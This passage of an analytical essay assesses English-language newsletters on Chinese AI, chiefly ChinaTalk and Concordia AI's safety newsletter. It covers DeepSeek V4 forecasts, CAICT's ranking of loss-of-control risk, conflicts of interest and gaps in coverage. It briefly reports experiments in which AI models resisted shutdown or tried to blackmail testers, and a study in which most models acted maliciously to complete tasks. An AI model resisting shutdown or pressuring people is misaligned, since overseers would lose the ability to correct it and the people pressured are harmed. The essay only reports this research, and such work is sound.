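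Peng's headlines don't suggest a campaign for Baidu. Of the 12 published between 20 January and 17 June 2025, one names Baidu and eight name DeepSeek. The articles could still favour Baidu by what they leave out, which readers can't judge from the headlines.

Schneider has a similar connection. The notes to Schneider's podcast episode *Overfit* list Kwai among the host's past employers. Kwai belongs to Kuaishou, the Chinese company behind the video generator Kling, which ChinaTalk covered in early 2026.

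### The V4 forecast and the model

DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026, so Peng's article can be compared with the released model. The table also includes other people's claims that Peng reported without endorsing.

| Claim in Peng's article | Basis | Outcome in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Release "this week" | General expectation | Weeks too early |
| Generates pictures and video as well as text | Financial Times | Wrong, V4 was a language model |
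| Uses sparse attention | Earlier DeepSeek models | Right |
| Uses mHC, extra connections between layers with limits that keep training stable | DeepSeek paper | Right |
| Uses Engram, a memory for looking up fixed facts | DeepSeek paper and code | Wrong for V4 |
| Could beat Claude and ChatGPT at long coding tasks | Press reports of internal tests | Slightly behind Claude Opus 4.5 on DeepSeek's own coding test |
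| Likely to beat all existing Chinese open models | Z.ai's co-founder, on X | Disputed |
| No second "DeepSeek moment" | Peng's own judgement | Right |

On the disputed claim, DeepSeek's report calls V4 the best open model overall but only level with its Chinese rivals Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on agent tasks. An AI-generated digest from Caixin Global (2026) cites tests by the firm Vals AI in which V4 ranked below Kimi K2.6. Trivium China's *DeepSeek's latest model underwhelms* (2026) reports that the release "landed flat", which supports Peng's doubts about another DeepSeek moment.

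Peng's predictions from DeepSeek's papers were more accurate than those from leaks. Even the one about Engram was only one model early. DeepSeek's report on V4 lists that type of memory as future work, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the September report on V4's successor, describes a model that includes it. The new model also accepts images, though it still produces only text. From outside, mHC and Engram must have looked about equally likely to appear in V4, because a paper shows what a lab is working on but not which product will include it. One leak, that DeepSeek gave Nvidia and AMD no early access to V4, was correct. This is a single forecast, which is too little to rate Peng as a forecaster.

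ChinaTalk's review of V4 translates a 36Kr report containing information that Peng could not have found in the papers. In the report, unnamed insiders attribute the missing image and video functions to shortages of computing power and cash. They also describe a serious training failure in mid-2025. These accounts are useful, but English readers get them third-hand, through 36Kr's reporting and a translation that Claude drafted and ChinaTalk edited.

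The review is less reliable on which chips DeepSeek used. Its introduction says V4 "probably" relies on Nvidia chips, but a later section states as fact that DeepSeek trained it on them. Fortune (2026), by contrast, reports that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's chips for training. ChinaTalk translates a Chinese blogger who went through the technical report and concluded, like the review, that training still used Nvidia's system. Nvidia therefore seems more likely, but the conflicting accounts make "probably" the better wording.

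ChinaTalk also applies a figure from DeepSeek's report too broadly. It says DeepSeek admits that V4 is three to six months behind the best models, but the report gives that estimate for reasoning tests, not for the model as a whole.

### Competition and safety in the headlines

ChinaTalk's review of 2025 compares its subscriber numbers with those of CFR, Brookings and the Atlantic Council, and its podcast audience with those of other foreign policy think tanks. Most of its ten emergency podcasts that year were about export controls, tariffs and other economic measures. Schneider ranked the 25 most important events in US-China relations this century, placing American chip controls seventh and the release of DeepSeek's R1 eighteenth. The list included no events concerning AI safety.

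This audience probably explains why ChinaTalk so often treats Chinese developments as a question of who is ahead. The V4 review compares Huawei's planned full-year output of its newest AI chip with one week of American production, adjusted for quality. That is the right comparison for studying export controls, but readers will find less about how Chinese companies prevent misuse.

ChinaTalk's *Sitemap* (2026) lists 50 headlines from January to about 20 March 2026. Roughly a dozen are about Chinese AI, mostly products, prices and companies. The others range from Iran and tariffs to Chinese short fiction. Only one headline, *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, is plainly about AI safety or AI regulation in China. Four concern a dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, a past donor to ChinaTalk.

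Peng's 12 headlines from the first half of 2025 cover models, training methods, companies and investors. None is about safety or regulation. Headlines undercount both subjects, since the title of the Z.ai interview doesn't indicate that Li discussed safeguards. But the articles on V4 show the same priorities. Although DeepSeek let anyone download the model, neither Peng's forecast nor ChinaTalk's review discusses whether the company tested it for dangerous capabilities.

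## Safety monitoring by Concordia AI

AI Safety in China covers little besides safety, so it includes items of narrow interest, such as a standards committee's new working group or a law professor's essay on catastrophic risk. The other three newsletters cover safety when readers vote for it or a guest mentions it.

The numbered issues have four regular parts: international governance, domestic governance, technical research and the views of Chinese experts. Policy entries usually follow the same layout. "Background" identifies the document, its date and its issuer, "Content" summarises it, and "Implications" gives Concordia AI's opinion.

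In issue #24, from December 2025, AI Safety in China used this layout for a government white paper on arms control. The summary includes the paper's warning about "increasingly prominent" risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals, which have both civilian and military uses. The "Implications" paragraph, which gives Concordia AI's views and not the Chinese government's, says this is apparently the first such warning in a document directly from the central government. It then suggests a more mundane explanation, that China wanted to draw attention to a workshop on AI and chemicals it had recently co-hosted.

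Regular monitoring is particularly good at showing a sequence of events. In spring 2026, AI Safety in China tracked the official response to OpenClaw, an AI agent that had spread quickly in China. The response came in several documents, each of which would have looked minor if translated on its own. The industry ministry's vulnerability database issued a warning on 5 February, and the national cybersecurity emergency team followed in mid-March. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", and TC260 then drafted a guide to installing, using and removing the software.

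The technical entries include less commentary. For instance, Concordia AI summarised a study by Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile that gave ten advanced models tasks they could complete only by doing something malicious. Eight misbehaved in more than 65% of cases, and better reasoning did not reduce the rate. Concordia AI reports the figures without assessing how realistic the tasks were, so researchers should read the paper before citing them.

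### From digests to briefs

The archive of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* shows that the newsletter changed format in 2026. The older issues were long, and issue #19 covered three months. Since September the regular issues have been called briefs, and each has a headline about its main story, with the other subjects listed after "Also". Concordia AI publishes longer analyses separately, such as a September article on whether it is safe for China to release its best models openly.

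The briefs are timelier, but their headlines are also easier to misuse. Nobody could cite the title "AI Safety in China #24" as evidence of anything. "China's AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks", the headline of Brief #28, is a complete claim that people can repeat without opening the issue. ("AIxBio" refers to the use of AI in biology, including to make biological weapons.)

Concordia AI also publishes a broader survey, *State of AI Safety in China*. It released the 2026 edition on 14 July, with an interactive website. The spring 2024 edition, Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), illustrates the approach. Its 107 slides cover policy, diplomacy and research. It counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced AI over the previous six months, and named 11 research groups that had written a large share of them.

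Concordia AI's database of technical safety papers later grew to more than 700, published between April 2023 and November 2025. The average of about 22 a month suggests that the field has grown, but Concordia AI decides which papers count as safety research, and a change in its criteria would also change the total.

### Tracing a claim about loss of control

A key takeaway in issue #24 is that "a major state-affiliated think tank" acknowledges the risk of losing control of AGI but gives it a medium-to-low priority. The full entry identifies the think tank as CAICT and describes a 58-page report released on 24 November 2025.

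The next step is to find the Chinese text. CAICT posts reports on its website, but two that it published within about two months have similar titles and are easy to confuse. The second has "2025" in its title and January 2026 on its cover.

| | November 2025 report | January 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Title in ChinAI | AI Safety/Security Research Report | AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report |
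| Where to read about it | AI Safety in China #24, ChinAI #351 | ChinAI #343 |
| Test results | Ratings of 15 coding models | Hallucination rates above 10% for language models |
| Loss of control | Medium-low priority | Named as a possible systemic problem |

CAICT's January report lists 技术失控, "technical loss of control", alongside failures of value alignment. It then describes foreign experiments in which models resisted being shut down or tried to blackmail their testers. These passages don't rank loss of control against other risks.

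ChinAI links to an English translation of the November report. Ding describes a 40-page file, whereas Concordia AI counted 58 pages. The date and coding results match, so it is probably the same report, but anyone quoting it should compare the cover and contents page with the translation. Useful search terms for the Chinese PDF are 失控 (loss of control), 自我意识 (self-awareness) and 优先级 (priority). "Medium-low priority" is Concordia AI's English, so the original wording could differ slightly.

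According to Concordia AI's summary, CAICT ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gives high priority to severe, likely risks that already appear in current systems. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries are a medium priority because they are common but less harmful. Loss of control over AGI ranks below these leaks. CAICT considers it very severe but unlikely in the near term, and recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

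This is a think-tank report, so it isn't binding, but it deserves attention because CAICT helps write standards and test models.

A fair summary is that CAICT, a government think tank, considers loss of control of AGI potentially very severe but not an urgent priority. "China fears loss of control" would attribute one think tank's view to the whole country and leave out its judgement that other problems should come first. "China dismisses loss of control" would also be wrong.

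The term 失控 ("loss of control") also needs checking. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing. In general use, it can mean that a machine stops working as intended or that people can no longer manage it. A faulty delivery robot could fit the first meaning without raising any question about AGI.

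### What changed by September 2026

Brief #28 appeared less than ten months after issue #24, and this time the warning came from a regulator. Concordia AI normally uses "China's AI regulator" for the CAC, which, unlike CAICT, can write binding rules. But a regulator can flag a risk in a speech, a policy framework or a regulation, and the headline doesn't show which. A researcher needs to read the underlying document to judge how much the warning matters.

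It fits a wider change in how openly senior officials and state bodies discussed the subject. In February, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* highlighted state media references to loss of control after a study session of the top leadership. The same month, CAICT released a new benchmark whose frontier risks included loss of control, deception and dangerous misuse. In June, Premier Li Qiang warned that humanity could lose control of AI if governments delayed regulation, according to OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents.

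There is less evidence that requirements for companies have changed. The tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of that benchmark. TC260's six priorities for the year included agents, data security and AI companions, but none was specifically about loss of control. The regulator's warning is consistent with CAICT's ranking, since officials can take a risk seriously and still consider it unlikely in the next few years.

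### Concordia AI's position

Concordia AI works in the field it covers. Its founder and chief executive, Brian Tse, was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before moving into AI safety and is affiliated with the Centre for the Governance of AI, according to his SCAI contributor profile, *Brian TSE* (2025). At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, Tse called for international agreement on red lines for the biggest AI risks, according to Concordia AI's account of the event. The newsletter's coverage of such risks therefore reflects its publisher's advocacy.

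Concordia AI also depends on some of the people it writes about. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, chairs TC260's AI safety working group, and one of the vice-chairs is from CAICT. Concordia AI joined that group in 2026. In July it held a safety forum in Shanghai and later listed Zhou among the prominent participants. These connections probably help Concordia AI understand what the committee is doing, but they also give it a reason not to embarrass anyone there.

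The newsletter discloses much of this, but not always where readers need it. The spring 2026 issue announces the TC260 membership in a closing section on Concordia AI's recent work. Much earlier in the issue, the entry on TC260's agent report mentions the new working group but not that Concordia AI had joined it.

The statement in the first issue rules out funding from governments and political groups, but not from foundations, companies or individual donors. If Concordia AI also sells advice, as social enterprises often do, its clients matter too. A full list of funders and clients would help readers more than a general assurance of independence.

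Concordia AI also evaluates models. It launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in late 2025, and *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* describes the first results. The platform tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, for risks in cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. This gives outsiders a comparison that Chinese developers' own announcements can't provide. However, the organisation grading these Chinese companies has many contacts in Chinese AI.

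In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, just after the launch of version 2.0 of its monitoring platform, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold. The models may have become more dangerous, but new tests or a new scoring method could also raise an index, so researchers should check what changed before quoting the increase as a trend.

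None of this is evidence of self-censorship. An organisation in Beijing has obvious reasons to be careful, but that doesn't show it left anything out. A better test would be to compare one of Concordia AI's summaries with the Chinese original and look for politically awkward passages missing from the summary. Even then, lack of space could explain an omission.

Public criticism of Concordia AI is hard to find. The most relevant criticism is of the broader view that Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety are converging. Alex Colville's *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025) disputes this view, which it attributes to researchers at the Carnegie Endowment and a co-founder of Anthropic. It cites a Chinese standard that lists 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Under the standard, companies must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and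 update it every month. One set of sample questions treats support for human rights as a possible threat to state power.

Colville also asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation programmes. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's work. Alibaba's model suggested some, along with government-sponsored ones. A few questions can't show how much these companies worry about loss of control, and a government can care about both political speech and dangerous AI. But Colville is right that a Chinese commitment to "AI safety" doesn't by itself show agreement with Western safety researchers.

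Concordia AI has reported some of the same evidence. Issue #24 of its newsletter reports CAICT's own observation that foreign tests concentrate on the most serious risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

### How selection affects the picture

A newsletter about safety naturally makes safety look important. With Concordia AI's newsletter, this effect comes mostly from the choice of news, because the comments are often quite sober. *AI Safety in China #21* reported that China's first national standards on AI security dealt with current harms, not emerging frontier risks. *AI Safety in China #23* noted that the new AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law created no new legal requirements. When experts at the World Internet Conference proposed emergency measures against catastrophic AI, Concordia AI pointed out that the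 official accounts of the main sessions barely mentioned AI.

Concordia AI sometimes reads too much into a text. In *AI Safety in China #20*, it took an essay's use of the slogan "safe, reliable, and controllable" as a sign of concern about loss of control. As in Xi's speech on AI hardware, "controllable" need not refer to that risk. The essay did discuss growing technological risks, but the slogan adds very little evidence of concern about loss of control.

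The larger problem is that after reading 20 entries on safety, readers still don't know how many other documents Chinese officials published about data centres, robots and industrial growth. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote in June of that year that China was talking more concretely about catastrophic risks, but had increasingly treated AI as a source of economic growth since the release of DeepSeek's R1. Local policy looks similar. *AI Policy in China*, a Concordia AI talk, covers six provincial-level governments with policies on AGI or large models. These policies mainly aimed to promote development, though they also included provisions on safety testing.

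The expert section is probably the most misleading part of the newsletter. Issue #24 has a long entry on Zhou Hui, a CASS legal scholar who wants the State Council to have the power to suspend dangerous AI development. Zhou admits that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether China needs a comprehensive AI law. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that many of these academic debates have had little influence on policy. Such entries are good evidence that serious people in China discuss extreme risks, but much weaker evidence of what the government will do.

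MIRI, an American research institute that works on the dangers of highly advanced AI, collects encouraging Chinese statements from official speeches and documents in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*. This is a reasonable way to argue that cooperation is possible. But both this paper and AI Safety in China were compiled by people looking for material on safety, so their agreement isn't a measure of Chinese priorities.

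### Enforcement, military AI and surveillance

Concordia AI covers the text of rules well. Its entry on AI companions, for example, compares the draft and final rules article by article. It covers what happens after rules are issued in much less detail. Issues #24 and #26 and the spring issue on companions report many rules, warnings and test results, but no fines, inspections or rejected filings.

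This is a serious gap, because in its January report CAICT describes special enforcement campaigns as one of the three core parts of Chinese AI regulation, alongside algorithm filing and safety assessment. CAICT mentions two campaigns from 2025, one against misuse of AI and one on platform algorithms, and acknowledges that much AI-generated content on short-video platforms still has no label. To follow enforcement, a researcher would do better to search the CAC's announcements for the campaign name 清朗 (*Qinglang*, "clear and bright") and compare the results with Chinese press reports.

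Concordia AI covers military AI mainly as a matter of diplomacy. The entry on the arms control white paper records China's position that people should keep control of weapons and that countries should avoid an AI arms race. The entry does not cover what the Chinese armed forces are buying or testing. The spring issue also lists a paper on jailbreaks from the National University of Defense Technology, a military university, but does not discuss the military connection.

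Surveillance gets even less space. The closest those three issues come to covering it is the Nanjing scholars' proposal to ban large-scale unlawful surveillance and restrict the state's use of AI. That proposal is an expert draft, and its ban would not cover surveillance that the law allows. Readers learn almost nothing about how the police already use AI.

### Sources for checking the newsletter

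ChinAI and ChinaTalk are of some help as checks, but they are not completely independent of Concordia AI, which recommends both in its reading lists. Carnegie's researchers have also organised a workshop with Concordia AI. Five other sources are useful for different checks.

- China AI Bulletin is another English-language source on Chinese AI. Comparing its choice of stories with Concordia AI's for the same weeks can reveal subjects that one of them left out.
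- AI Under Heaven comes from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), which has written extensively about Chinese surveillance and military technology. ASPI has its own security focus, so it's a better complement to Concordia AI than a neutral referee.
- ETO Scout, from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, helps readers find Chinese-language articles on technology and gives English summaries. It's useful for seeing how much of the discussion is about something other than safety.
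- CSET's translations cover many policy papers and reports in full. Readers should still check who wrote the original, as the confusion over the scholars' AI Law shows.
- China Law Translate publishes English versions of Chinese laws, regulations and drafts. It is the best of the five for checking whether a rule says "must" and whom it applies to.
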